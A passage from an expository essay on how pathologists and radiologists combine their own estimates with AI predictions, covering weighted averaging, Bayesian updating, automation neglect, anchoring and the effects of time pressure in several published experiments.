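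Collins also thinks that people more often move too little. He reanalysed data from an experiment by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) in which some participants could alter a statistical model's forecasts. Those who could change ten of the forecasts made them less accurate, while those who could adjust forecasts by only a limited amount left accuracy about the same. He also cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in which people working with AI usually did worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

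The meta-analysis doesn't show whether people give AI predictions too much weight or too little. In the example with errors of 10 and 20, averaging does worse than the better estimate alone, so the clinician has given the AI too little weight if its estimate is the better one and too much if hers is. Collins's conclusion also assumes that the AI is usually more accurate, which he says is true of most statistical tasks. Radiologists have also underweighted AI predictions, but the pathologists' network made many errors on about half of the images.

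### What a verdict on 0.44 would require

Relative accuracy is the first thing to establish, and it takes no new experiment. Researchers can put the true percentage, T, in place of F in the weighted-average formula and fit

T − I = w(A − I) + error

by least squares. The result is the weight that would have minimised the squared error in those cases. It takes the error correlation into account automatically, because the method uses the actual pairs of estimates. Anyone can do this with the published data, although 20 images would give an imprecise answer.

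The best weight for the AI's prediction can be roughly estimated from the published counts, in which the AI was closer to the truth in 297 cases and further away in 234. If both errors were unbiased, independent and normally distributed, the participants' typical error would be about 1.2 times the AI's, and the best weight would be 0.59. The measured weight of 0.44 would then be too low, and the true weight would be lower still if session noise has inflated the measurement. But the network was very accurate on some images and poor on others. A few very large errors could make its expected squared error larger than the participants' even though it was closer more often, and the best weight would then be below 0.5.

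The improvement in accuracy with AI help doesn't settle the question either. With a constant weight on the AI prediction, the final estimate has a lower squared error than the independent one whenever that weight is less than twice the best weight. If the participants gave the AI a weight of 0.44 and their squared error fell, the best weight could be anything above 0.22.

Squared error may also be the wrong measure, because it treats an overestimate and an underestimate of the same size as equally bad. In this task, however, an overestimate near the 25% threshold can lead to a false negative. *Forecast combinations* reports that the best weights depend strongly on this kind of asymmetry.

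Even if a weight of 0.44 turned out to be too high for accuracy, the participants might not have been biased, because they may have lacked the information to choose a better one. Hullman and colleagues argue that researchers can attribute a loss to bias only if participants received the information a perfectly rational person would need to find the best answer. They reviewed 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions. Of the 39 that drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, only 10 met this standard in at least one condition. Rosbach and colleagues describe a training session on the interface and the task, but they mention no accuracy figure for the AI and no feedback on its errors. Participants had to guess the AI's accuracy from general experience and whatever they could infer from the dots.

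The best weight can differ from image to image. Suppose the clinician's typical error is always 15, while the AI's is 5 on half the images and 20 on the rest, and their errors are independent. If she can tell the two kinds of image apart, she should give the AI a weight of 0.90 on the first and 0.36 on the second, and her average error variance will be 83. If she can't, the best single weight is 0.51 and the variance is 109. Using 0.44 throughout instead of 0.51 raises the variance only to 112. Failing to recognise the images on which the AI does badly therefore adds about ten times as much variance as using a slightly wrong average weight.

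In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) separate these two losses when a person must choose between her own answer and the AI's. Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely overall. Discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases. They measure both by the payoff lost, because the distance from the ideal rate of reliance can be misleading. For example, if the person and the AI are equally uninformative, every rate of reliance does equally badly.

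Many researchers use a simpler standard. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review, defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect AI advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Guo and colleagues point out that these definitions can make the same experiment support opposite conclusions. A team that does better than the human alone but worse than the AI alone seems to rely on the AI too little. Yet most of its losses may come from accepting wrong recommendations, which counts as over-reliance under these definitions. Both can be true when people have trouble telling good predictions from bad ones. Training them to trust the AI less would then reduce the errors they adopt from it but could make their estimates less accurate overall.

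## Blending probabilities: the radiologist experiment

A weighted average suits tumour cell percentage because the pathologist and the AI are both estimating a quantity in the tissue, and their errors partly cancel. An 80% probability of pneumonia, by contrast, describes how strongly the evidence points to a disease the patient either has or doesn't have. Two separate pieces of evidence can justify a firmer conclusion than either does alone, but a weighted average can never go above the higher of its two inputs.

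Suppose half of a clinic's patients have a certain disease. A doctor examines one patient and estimates an 80% probability of disease, and an unrelated blood test also gives 80%. Any weighted average of the two is 80%, but the correct answer is 94%.

### Odds and likelihood ratios

We can calculate the 94% using odds. The odds of a disease are the probability that the patient has it divided by the probability that she doesn't, so 80% corresponds to odds of 4. Half the clinic's patients have the disease, so the odds start at 1. The examination and the blood test each multiply the odds by 4, giving odds of 16, or a probability of 16/17, which is 94%.

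The multiplier is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common a result is among patients with the disease than among patients without it. Suppose a radiologist's independent estimate is 30%, which is odds of 0.43, and the AI's result has a likelihood ratio of 9. The new odds are 3.86, which is a probability of 79%. This is Bayes' rule, and it works in this simple form only if the AI's evidence is independent of hers once we know whether the patient has the disease.

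AI systems usually display a probability instead of a likelihood ratio. If 15% of patients have the disease, the starting odds are 0.18, and a likelihood ratio of 9 raises them to 1.59. A well-calibrated AI would therefore show 61%. The radiologist's 30% and the AI's 61% combine to 79%, which is higher than both because each is well above the 15% that applied before anyone looked at the X-ray.

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The radiologist's log-odds are −0.85, the logarithm of 9 is 2.20, and their sum of 1.35 corresponds to 79%. The economist David Grether proposed a model in 1980 that puts a weight on each term:

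final log-odds = b × log(AI's likelihood ratio) + d × own log-odds

Correct updating means that b and d are both 1. If b is less than 1, the person treats the AI's evidence as weaker than it is.

### Chest X-rays with and without the AI

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, working paper, 2023, revised November 2025) fits this model to the answers of 227 professional radiologists, who read chest X-rays from 324 past patients of Stanford's hospital system. The AI was CheXpert, a neural network trained on 224,316 chest X-rays.

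Participants always saw the X-ray. The researchers showed or withheld the AI predictions, and separately showed or withheld the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not use. For each possible finding, participants set a slider to the probability that it was present. The main analysis covers two broad findings: airspace opacity (a cloudy area in the lung) and abnormalities of the heart and the middle of the chest.

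Many of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers used the average judgment of five experienced chest radiologists from another hospital as the standard of correctness. They counted a finding as present if that average was above 50%. By this standard, the two main findings were present in about 15% of cases.

The experiment had three designs:

| Design | Radiologists | What each of them read |
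|---|---|---|
| 1 | 159 | 60 patients once each, 15 in each of the four conditions |
| 2 | 33 | 60 patients four times each, once in each condition, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient |
| 3 | 35 | 50 patients twice each, first without the AI and then with it |

Estimating b and d requires a pair of readings of the same patient by the same person, one with the AI and one without. The estimates therefore come from the 68 radiologists in designs 2 and 3, who supplied 11,420 such pairs.

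Before starting, participants read how the AI had performed in earlier research and looked at its predictions for 50 example X-rays. This gave them a better basis for judging its accuracy than the pathologists had in Rosbach and colleagues' experiment. Afterwards, only 16% said they thought the AI was inaccurate.

### A more accurate AI that did not help

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the participants. Accuracy here means the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the finding gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen patient without it. For the AI, that chance was 85%.

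But the AI's lead depends on whose judgments count as correct. When Agarwal and colleagues replaced the five specialists' judgments with the average judgment of the other participants, the AI beat only 43% or 48% of participants, depending on whether those judgments were made with clinical history. This doesn't show that the 78% is wrong, because participants may share habits that the second standard would count as correct. However, the AI's superiority is less certain than the 78% suggests.

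Participants did use the AI. When they could see its predictions, their answers were on average about 17 percentage points away from them, compared with about 21 when they couldn't. But seeing the predictions did not detectably reduce the average distance between their answers and the specialists' standard, which was about 23 points. Clinical history reduced that distance by 4%.

The average combines gains and losses. Readings improved when the AI was confident that a finding was absent and got worse when its prediction was in the middle of the range. Agarwal and colleagues also report that the AI helped radiologists who had been uncertain and harmed those who had been confident that a finding was absent. This second pattern is weaker evidence because session noise could produce some of it. The first pattern avoids this problem because it sorts cases by the AI's prediction, which is the same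 at every reading.

### Automation neglect

The estimates are b = 0.26 and d = 0.87, so radiologists gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of the weight it would have in correct updating, and their own evidence nearly full weight. Agarwal and colleagues define automation neglect as b < d and automation bias as b > d. Their definition of automation bias is narrower than the usual one.

For the radiologist who starts at 30% and receives evidence with a likelihood ratio of 9, the estimated weights give

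0.26 × 2.20 + 0.87 × (−0.85) = −0.17

or a probability of about 46%, leaving out the model's constant. She has treated a likelihood ratio of 9 as if it were 1.8.

Automation neglect wastes information, but it can't explain why the AI sometimes made readings worse. Suppose the radiologist recommends a follow-up whenever her probability exceeds 50%. Correct updating would take her to 79%, and she would recommend one. Automation neglect leaves her at 46%, so she recommends none. She would have done the same without the AI, so her decision is no better or worse. Agarwal and colleagues prove the general result for d = 1 and b below 1. In that case, a person's estimate moves in the right direction but not far enough, so whenever the AI changes her decision, it changes to the one that correct updating would give.

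### Counting the same shadow twice

The harm can instead come from counting evidence twice. The AI's prediction is based on the same X-ray the radiologist reads, so she has already used some of the AI's evidence.

Suppose 15% of patients have the disease and the X-ray shows a shadow that is four times as common in patients who have it. The radiologist notices the shadow and estimates a 41% chance of disease. The AI has detected the same shadow and nothing else, so it also predicts 41%. She has learned nothing new, so she should stay at 41%. If she treats the AI's prediction as independent evidence, she multiplies her odds by 4 again and arrives at 74%. Even if she gives the AI a weight of only 0.26 and her own log-odds a weight of 0.87, she ends up at 51% and recommends a follow-up because of a shadow she had already counted.

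Agarwal and colleagues call this signal dependence neglect, and it can also move a radiologist's estimate in the wrong direction. An AI prediction of 30% is twice the 15% starting rate, so by itself it is evidence for the disease. But if the radiologist estimated 80% from the same image, the AI's much lower figure may mean that she read too much into the image. If she ignores the overlap, she will count the 30% as further support and raise her estimate.

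To test for this mistake, the researchers used a machine-learning model to estimate how strong the AI's evidence was given the radiologist's own reading, then compared that with its strength alone. In 21.5% of assessments, the two estimates pointed in opposite directions, and seeing the AI's prediction moved radiologists 4.3 points further from the standard. In 24.7%, they pointed the same way and the AI's evidence was at least as strong after allowing for overlap with the radiologist's reading, and seeing the prediction brought radiologists 11.1 points closer. In the remaining 53.8%, the estimates pointed the same way but the overlap made the AI's evidence weaker, and radiologists ended up 3.3 points further away.

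These changes, weighted by each group's share, add up to almost zero, which fits the lack of an average benefit. The groups depend partly on the radiologists' unaided readings, so session noise may have affected the size of the changes.

The model in which radiologists ignore overlap also fitted the answers much better than two models in which they allow for it. It scored 1.6 on a measure of misfit where lower is better, compared with 29.4 and 28.4 for the other two. The researchers had not preregistered this comparison.

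Nor is this mistake limited to yes-or-no diagnoses. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) gives a formula for the expected error when someone estimates a quantity and wrongly treats the AI's information as independent of her own. The formula implies that AI help makes her less accurate than she is alone if the overlap, on a scale where 0 means none, exceeds

½ + ½ × (precision of the AI's information / precision of her own)

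The radiologist's precision here includes what she knew before seeing the case. If the AI's information is a quarter as precise as hers, using it makes her estimate less accurate once the overlap passes 0.625. Pathologists could make this mistake too when they and a neural network judge the same cells.

### When two errors offset each other

Underweighting the AI can partly make up for ignoring overlap. In the case with a likelihood ratio of 9, the radiologist's 46% is too low if the AI's evidence is entirely new to her. But if she has already used most of that evidence, and what remains has a likelihood ratio of only 2, correct updating takes her from 30% to 46%. The estimated weights give the same figure because the two errors cancel in this case.

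*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Bennouna, 2026) analyses this trade-off mathematically. The level of trust that makes decisions most accurate depends on how capable the AI is and how much its information overlaps with the person's. If people ignore the overlap, a more capable AI can make them less accurate. In data on people working with chatbots, Bennouna finds that AI help raised their accuracy by 21 points, even though they gave the AI's information only about a quarter of the weight Bayes' rule prescribes. Correcting their trust would have added about 2.6 points more with GPT-4o and almost nothing with the weaker Llama-3.1-8b.

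Telling radiologists to trust the AI more could therefore backfire, because they would also give more weight to evidence they had already counted. Agarwal and colleagues instead consider dividing the work. Given how their participants used the AI, the best policy would assign most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its prediction. If radiologists updated correctly, many more cases would go to a radiologist with AI help.

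These participants read past cases and got no feedback, so neglect might fade with regular use. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) examines radiologists who used an AI for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, in clinical practice. Disagreement with the AI fell sharply after its introduction, although radiologists continued to differ widely. The drop is consistent with radiologists giving the AI more weight, but it doesn't show that the weight moved closer to the correct one.

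### Borrowing other radiologists' readings

Session noise in the unaided readings can inflate b, just as it can inflate the pathologists' coefficient of 0.44. Agarwal and colleagues correct for this noise with other radiologists' unaided readings of the same case. In the simplest form of the method, the researcher first predicts each radiologist's log-odds from the other radiologists' readings, then uses the predicted value in the regression in place of the one she gave. Suppose a radiologist would usually give an X-ray 30%, but one afternoon she says 10%. Her lapse doesn't affect the others' answers, so it doesn't enter the predicted value. Statisticians call the other radiologists' readings instruments.

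The researchers used a more general version, which chooses b and d so that the model's remaining errors are unrelated to the instruments. They report that the correction changed the size of the estimates but not the qualitative findings.

The correction removes session noise, but it also removes anything that one radiologist consistently sees in an image and her colleagues don't. The estimate of d therefore describes how she weighs the part of her judgment that others share. She might give more weight to impressions that only she has. The same method would work for the pathologists, since all 28 judged the same images, but with only 20 images the result would be imprecise.

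Memory is a separate concern in design 2, where a radiologist might see the AI prediction for a patient in one session and read the same X-ray unaided in a later one. If she remembered the prediction, her supposedly independent estimate would already contain some of the AI's influence, and b would come out too low. The researchers checked whether AI predictions from the first session still pulled answers toward them in the second. They found no such effect, although predictions shown in the current session did have one. The check rules out a lasting memory of the AI's prediction, but not session noise, since a radiologist who has forgotten that prediction has probably forgotten her own estimate as well.

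### Two reasons to doubt the 0.26

When a radiologist sets the slider to 30%, the finding may be present in more or fewer than 30% of such cases. Agarwal and colleagues repeated the analysis after converting each unaided answer into a calibrated probability. The weight on the AI rose to 0.59, and the weight on the radiologist's own judgment fell to 0.62. With these weights, a calibrated 30% and a likelihood ratio of 9 give a final estimate of 68%, much closer to the correct 79%.

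The model that doesn't account for overlap still fitted best, but its two weights were now nearly equal. Both were well below 1, so radiologists still underused the AI's evidence. It is much less certain that they favoured their own evidence over the AI's, because that finding depends on taking their stated probabilities literally. But all the models fitted much worse after the conversion, so 0.59 isn't clearly the better estimate.

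A single value of b may also be the wrong description. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (*Learning from an Unknown DGP*, 2026) asked 377 people to estimate the probability that a person in a photograph was over 21, before and after receiving an AI prediction of "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21". The AI predicted "over" for 83% of people over 21 and about 30% of those under 21, a likelihood ratio of about 2.8.

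Participants who began at 10% or below and then saw "over" moved from 2.5% to 31.8% on average. Correct updating from 2.5% gives only 6.6%. Those who began between 40% and 50% moved about 8 points, when correct updating would have moved them about 24. In Grether's model, b would have to be nearly 3 for the first group and about 0.3 for the second.

The large shift from 2.5% may have been sensible. Participants classified only 62% of the photographs correctly by themselves, so many had no good reason to be so certain. But Grether's model also fitted worse than two other models, both of which resemble the weighted-average formula. In one of them, people move a fixed share of the way from their own probability toward a typical value that agrees with the AI. So people may average probabilities even though this is the wrong way to combine evidence.

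The photograph task differs from radiology because the AI gave a verdict without a probability and the participants were not experts. When Agarwal and colleagues added nonlinear terms to their model, the line between following up and not following up barely moved.

### Anchoring as an exponent

Rastogi and colleagues use a similar equation but define anchoring as the opposite of what the radiologists did. In odds form, their model is

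final odds = (evidence from the case)^α × (AI's likelihood ratio)^β × (prior odds)^γ

Taking logarithms turns an exponent on a ratio into a multiplier, so β plays the same role as b. If α and γ are equal, both correspond to d. Rastogi and colleagues define anchoring as β greater than 1, with less weight on the other terms. A person with β = 1.5 would treat a likelihood ratio of 9 as 27. If she gave her own estimate of 30% full weight, she would answer 92%.

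This definition matches the idea that anchoring is a bias only when the pull exceeds what the information justifies. But the model assumes that the person perceives the AI's output and the case's other information as independent, so someone who counts the same shadow twice, once in the image and once through the AI's output, can have β = 1 and look rational.

Rastogi and colleagues also don't estimate β. They measure how often people agree with the AI in yes-or-no decisions, which should rise as β does. Agreement also rises when people know little about the case themselves, so a high rate does not show that β exceeds 1. The rate is more useful for comparing the same task under different conditions, as in their experiments on the effect of time.

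### Why the pathologists "anchored" and the radiologists "neglected"

Both groups' estimates moved toward the AI's. The table shows several possible answers from the radiologist if her independent estimate is 30% and the AI shows 61%, again assuming that 15% of patients have the disease and that the AI's evidence is independent of hers.

| How she answers | Final probability | Weight of advice |
|---|---|---|
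| Ignores the AI | 30% | 0 |
| Uses b = 0.26 and d = 0.87 | 46% | 0.51 |
| Copies the AI | 61% | 1 |
| Updates correctly | 79% | 1.58 |
| Anchors with β = 1.5 | 92% | 1.98 |

At 46%, she has moved about halfway to the AI prediction. This would count as anchoring for Rosbach and colleagues, who included any systematic shift toward the AI, but as neglecting the AI for Agarwal and colleagues, who compare her with correct updating. The 0.51 and the 0.26 are the same answer on different scales, so 0.44 and 0.26 don't show that pathologists relied on AI more than radiologists did.

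The treatment of noise adds to the contrast, because session noise probably inflated the pathologists' coefficient, while Agarwal and colleagues tried to remove its effect from their own.

To judge the pathologists by Agarwal and colleagues' standard, we would need to know the best linear weight for their task.

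## Time pressure and limited cognitive resources

Clinicians may give the AI's prediction more weight when they are in a hurry. In the pathologist experiment, half the images came with a ten-second countdown, and Rosbach and colleagues fitted their regression separately to the timed and untimed answers. The coefficient on the AI prediction was 0.41 without the countdown and 0.48 with it.

If clinicians give more weight to an AI's prediction under time pressure, the AI influences them most when they have little time to check it. Several theories predict this increase in weight, but they disagree about its cause and therefore about what would help.

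### Why a hurried clinician might stay close to the AI

Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people adjust from a starting value and usually stop too soon. In *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic*, Epley and Gilovich (2006) suggest that this happens because people stop at the first value that seems plausible, unless they are able and willing to search for a more accurate one. Suppose a pathologist starts from the AI's prediction of 40% and would find anything between 15% and 30% plausible for the image. She adjusts downward and stops at 30%, although her best guess would be 20% if she kept going. If she is working against a countdown, she may stop before she reaches 30%.

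Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, turned this idea into a formula. A person adjusts in steps of equal size with a pause between them, so after t seconds

adjustment = step size × (t / pause, rounded down)

until she has taken as many steps as she is going to take. If the pathologist moves 3 points every two seconds and takes at most four steps, she gets from 40% to 28% in eight seconds. A five-second limit would stop her at 34%, but a ten-second limit would make no difference because she would already have finished. A deadline therefore strengthens anchoring only if it interrupts the adjustment.

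Stopping early can also be sensible. Collins cites an argument by Griffiths, Lieder and Goodman (2015) that anchoring and adjustment can be "resource-rational", meaning the best strategy once the time and effort of thinking are counted. Suppose each further look at the image halves the distance between the pathologist's current answer and the 20% she would settle on after unlimited study. If she starts at 40%, her error is 20 points, and it falls to 10, 5, 2.5 and 1.25 with successive looks. If the time and effort of each look matter as much to her as 2 points of error, she does best to stop after three looks, at 22.5%. If they matter as much as 6 points on a busy day, she does best to stop after one, at 30%. A lighter workload would change this calculation, but a warning about anchoring wouldn't.

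If checking the AI takes effort, she might also not adjust at all and just enter its 40%. Under time pressure, deferring in this way should produce more exact copies of the AI prediction, while stopping adjustment early should produce compromises closer to it. Both raise the mean weight, so the coefficients of 0.41 and 0.48 can't distinguish them. Counting the exact copies in each condition would help, and Rosbach and colleagues have published the answers needed to do it.

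The last explanation is that a person who looks at an image hurriedly makes a less accurate estimate, so she should give more weight to the AI's. This explanation doesn't involve a starting value or a reluctance to think.

### Tests of the adjustment theory

An AI prediction may not be the kind of anchor that people adjust from. Epley and Gilovich developed their theory for values that people generate themselves, such as 0°C as a starting point for estimating the freezing point of vodka. In *Are adjustments insufficient?* (2004), they reported that uncertain values from an outside source do not trigger the same process. Simmons, LeBoeuf and Nelson disagree in *The Effect of Accuracy Motivation on Anchoring and Adjustment* (2010), suggesting that people may adjust from such values too, but that the adjustment is hard to detect when they are unsure which direction to adjust in. A pathologist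 could easily doubt the AI's 40% without knowing whether it is too high or too low.

If adjustment takes effort, anchoring should be stronger in people whose attention is partly occupied. *Replicating Epley and Gilovich* (Röseler, Bögler and colleagues, 2022) tested this in three replications with 653 participants. Anchoring was robust, but it was no stronger under cognitive load. It also did not depend on whether people had been warned about anchoring or on how much they enjoy thinking.

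Earlier direct tests of time pressure gave mixed results. Yik and colleagues (2019) found stronger anchoring when people had limited time to judge the feelings of characters in stories, while Zong and Guo (2022) found no difference in price judgments. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues point out that none of these tests was preregistered, so they ran four preregistered studies with 898 participants in total.

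In the first study, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after seeing a hint that was either twice or half the true length. Some had two minutes for 30 rivers and the others had no limit. The limit cut the median time from 266 seconds to 124. High hints led to longer estimates than low hints, by 1,629 km with the limit and 1,507 km without it. The difference between those two figures is well within what chance would produce. In the fourth study, 368 people answered general-knowledge questions, and a seven-second limit reduced their average answering time from 9.9 seconds to 4.2. Anchoring was again strong, and the limit again had no detectable effect on it.

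The other two studies are less informative because they didn't produce ordinary anchoring. In one, participants marked distances between cities on a visual scale, and their answers moved away from the anchor. In the other, participants chose between two possible answers, and the anchor made no detectable difference.

Röseler and colleagues conclude that psychologists should discard the current version of the theory. But when other researchers asked people in a price negotiation to record each step of their thinking, the participants reported moving away from the anchor in one direction, a bit at a time, which is some evidence for the theory. A time limit could also have a small effect that these studies missed. The spread of answers in the river study is compatible with anchoring up to a third stronger under the limit, so that study could have missed an increase as small as the one in the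 pathologists' AI coefficient, about a sixth.

*Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment* (Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues, 2017) tested the resource-rational theory with an estimation task that varied the penalties for taking time and for making errors separately. According to Röseler and colleagues, participants relied more on the anchor when the penalty for time was high, as the theory predicts, but the task was so unusual that it's hard to say whether the effect was anchoring.

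### The pathologists under a countdown

| | No countdown | Countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient on the AI prediction | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Coefficient on the independent estimate | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Mean normalised reliance index | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Mean error without the AI (points) | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Mean error with the AI (points) | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Negative consultations | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Mean error in those consultations (points) | 19.4 | 27.8 |

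For the pathologist who would have estimated 20% alone and who sees an AI prediction of 40%, these coefficients give a final estimate of 27.8% without the countdown and 29.2% with it, leaving out the intercept and her personal baseline. Both estimates are above the 25% threshold, so she passes the sample for sequencing either way. The countdown changes her decision only if the AI prediction is between about 31% and 33%, where it moves her estimate above the threshold.

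The two AI coefficients come from separate regressions, and Rosbach and colleagues report no test of the difference between them. In their other regressions, on 297 and 234 cases, the AI coefficient has a standard error of 0.03 or 0.04. If the regressions on 280 cases are about as precise, the difference of 0.07 has a standard error of roughly 0.05 and could easily be due to chance. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because these regressions lack a baseline for each image. A better analysis would fit one regression to all 560 cases, with terms that let the two weights change under the countdown.

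The difference in the reliance index between the two conditions was statistically significant (p = 0.017) in a test comparing each participant's two averages. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* reports almost the same averages for the two conditions, 0.49 and 0.55, from the same answers.

### More reliance or more noise?

Even a significant difference would not prove that the participants gave the AI more weight. Session noise inflates both the AI coefficient and the reliance index, and estimates made in ten seconds are probably noisier than those made with more time.

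In the earlier example, the clinician's error and the AI's error each have a standard deviation of 15 points, and half the clinician's error variance is session noise. A clinician who ignores the AI then has an apparent AI coefficient, c, of 0.21. In the experiment, the mean unaided error was about 13% larger under the countdown. If the standard deviation of the clinician's error grows by the same proportion, from 15 to 16.9 points, and all the added error is session noise, c rises to 0.28.

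With c at 0.21, the measured coefficient of 0.41 corresponds to a true weight of 0.25. If that weight stays exactly the same under the countdown, the measured coefficient becomes

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.28 = 0.46

so noise alone would produce about five of the seven hundredths by which the coefficient rose. To reach the full 0.48, the true weight would only have to increase from 0.25 to 0.27. Nor does the sum of the two coefficients, which is 0.98 in both conditions, count against this explanation. In the example, the extra noise lowers the sum by only 0.02, and with a calibrated AI it wouldn't lower it at all.

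This argument is weakest on the unaided error, which may not have risen. Rosbach and colleagues found a significant increase with a one-tailed test (p = 0.045), which counts only a change in the predicted direction as evidence. A two-tailed test would have given p = 0.09. In their main analysis, which included the estimates made with the AI, they found no significant effect of time pressure on accuracy (p = 0.19).

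If the countdown did make the participants less accurate on their own, they should have relied on the AI more. If both errors again start at 15 points and are independent, the best weight on the AI is 0.50. When the clinician's error grows to 16.9 points and the AI's stays the same, the best weight rises to 0.56. The measured coefficient rose by about as much, 0.07, so even if that increase was real, it might have been the right response.

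The accuracy figures are consistent with this. AI help reduced the mean error by 1.8 points without the countdown and by 3.1 points with it. Rosbach and colleagues suggest that the AI may have offset some of the harm from time pressure, although the difference between the two reductions was not significant (p = 0.46).

### Larger errors, but no more of them

People followed bad predictions no more often with a countdown than without one, with 19 negative consultations in each condition, but their errors were larger. In these consultations, the AI-aided estimates missed the truth by an average of 27.8 points with a countdown, compared with 19.4 points without one. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure makes automation bias more severe but not more frequent, and they attribute this to greater reliance on the AI.

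The difference is 8.4 points, and its standard error, calculated from the published standard deviations, is about 6.2, so this too could be chance. Rosbach and colleagues treated the comparison as descriptive because it had so few cases. The negative consultations also came from few images, and one image with a very poor AI prediction could shift either average by several points.

The increase in the average weight is also far too small to explain the larger errors. Raising the weight by 0.07 moves an estimate by 7% of the distance between the independent estimate and the AI prediction. For that to be 8.4 points, the independent estimate and the AI prediction would have to be 120 points apart on a scale from 0 to 100. If the larger errors weren't chance, something else must account for most of them, such as worse AI predictions in those cases or a few participants who simply copied its predictions.

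Time pressure also appeared to weaken the participants' tendency to favour predictions that agreed with their own errors. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, the coefficient linking the AI's distance from a participant's independent estimate to the AI's distance from their final answer was 0.65 without the countdown and 0.56 with it. Rosbach and colleagues suggest that people under pressure accept the AI's advice whether or not it matches their own judgement, so that automation bias overshadows confirmation bias.

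This is probably the previous result in a different form. With a fixed weight, that coefficient is 1 − w, so 0.65 and 0.56 correspond to weights of 0.35 and 0.44 on the AI. The paper does not repeat its comparison of near and distant predictions for the timed and untimed images, so we can't tell whether confirmation bias changed.

### Predicting students' grades in 10 to 25 seconds

Rosbach and colleagues cite an experiment by Rastogi and colleagues as evidence that time limits make it harder to adjust away from an AI's prediction. The 47 participants, recruited through the crowdwork site Amazon Mechanical Turk, predicted whether students would pass or fail a class. For each student, they saw the AI's prediction and ten facts, such as past failures and weekly study hours. Before the test, they practised on 15 students and learned the correct answer each time.

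In the test, participants assessed 36 students in four blocks, with 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per student. The order of the time limits was random, and participants couldn't move on until the time had run out. For eight of the students, the researchers reversed a correct AI prediction to measure whether participants would reject it when they knew enough to see that it was wrong.

Participants rejected the reversed predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% of the time when they had 25. In a linear fit, the rejection rate rose by about one percentage point per second (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 1.8). For the other 28 students, participants disagreed with the AI only about 10% of the time, however long they had, so more time didn't make them more likely to disagree in general.

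Collins is unconvinced by the statistics. The confidence interval barely excludes zero, and it comes from the only test that Rastogi and colleagues report for the pattern. They didn't preregister the test, and some of the many other ways to test the effect of time might have given a different answer. The data aren't public, so nobody else can try them. Collins also suspects a mistake in the chart, because he finds 10% disagreement unbelievably low. The AI was wrong about a quarter of those 28 students, so participants must have accepted many of its errors.

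The test is also small. Each participant saw only two reversed predictions at each time limit, so the 48% and the 67% each come from at most 94 answers.

Even if the increase is real, it may have occurred because people judge the cases better themselves when they have more time to read and weigh the ten facts. Nobody did the task without the AI at different time limits, so this effect wasn't measured. If people working alone would get 55% of these cases right in 10 seconds and 75% in 25 seconds, they would reject more of the reversed predictions when they had longer, even if they gave the AI the same weight throughout. As with the pathologists, it is hard to tell a change in how much people rely on the AI from a change in how well they can judge the case themselves.

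### Giving uncertain cases more time

If time does help people reject wrong predictions, more of it should go to the cases where the AI is most likely to be wrong. Rastogi and colleagues worked out the best way to divide a fixed amount of time between high-confidence and low-confidence AI predictions. They assume that extra time improves decisions only when the AI has low confidence, because when it has high confidence, people may use the time to reason their way to abandoning a correct answer. Under that assumption, every high-confidence case should get the minimum time, and the rest should be divided among the low-confidence cases.

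For example, suppose a pathologist has an hour for 20 samples and the AI is unsure about five of them. If each sample needs at least two minutes, spending the minimum on the other 15 takes half an hour and leaves six minutes for each of the five uncertain ones.

Rastogi and colleagues tested the rule with 479 new participants on the same kind of task. They trained the AI on only seven of the ten facts, so participants had some information that it lacked. One group worked without the AI and had 25 seconds per student. The other groups saw its predictions and had about the same total time as one another, divided in different ways. The table shows their accuracy overall and in the cases where the AI had low confidence and was wrong.

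| Group | Seconds per student | Accuracy, all cases | Accuracy, AI unsure and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 25 | 61.9% | 61.8% |
| Constant time | 18 | 61.5% | 36.4% |
| Random time | 10 or 25 | 61.1% | 36.2% |
| Time by AI confidence | 25 if low, 10 if high | 61.0% | 37.5% |
| Time by AI confidence, with the confidence shown | 25 if low, 10 if high | 61.9% | 43.8% |

Extra time alone, 25 seconds instead of 18, added only one percentage point to the last column, where we would expect about seven from the slope in the first experiment. With 25 seconds, participants who saw the AI's wrong prediction still did 24 points worse than those who had no AI, so a shortage of time wasn't the main reason they stuck to the wrong answer.

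Telling participants that the AI had low confidence seems to have helped more. But no group saw the confidence label without also getting the extra time, so Rastogi and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the two effects. The gain also disappeared in the overall figures. Collins points out that whenever participants rejected more of the AI's wrong predictions, they also rejected more of its correct ones.

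The results for high-confidence cases went against the theory. Participants whose time depended on the AI's confidence had only 10 seconds for these cases, so they should have agreed with the AI more often than other participants did. They agreed 84% of the time, compared with about 88% in the groups with constant or random times. Rastogi and colleagues suspect that these participants had come to distrust the AI because they spent most of their time on the cases where it did badly.

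The rule also depends on how well the AI's confidence matches its accuracy. In this experiment the AI was right in only 70% of its high-confidence cases, so people had the least time for many of its mistakes. More time might not have helped, since participants without the AI answered only 29.8% of these misjudged cases correctly. In tumour cell estimates, uncertainty about an AI prediction of 70% hardly matters if the threshold is 25%, so a pathologist would do better to spend her spare minutes on samples near the threshold than on every sample where the AI is unsure.

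### A countdown and a full tray of slides

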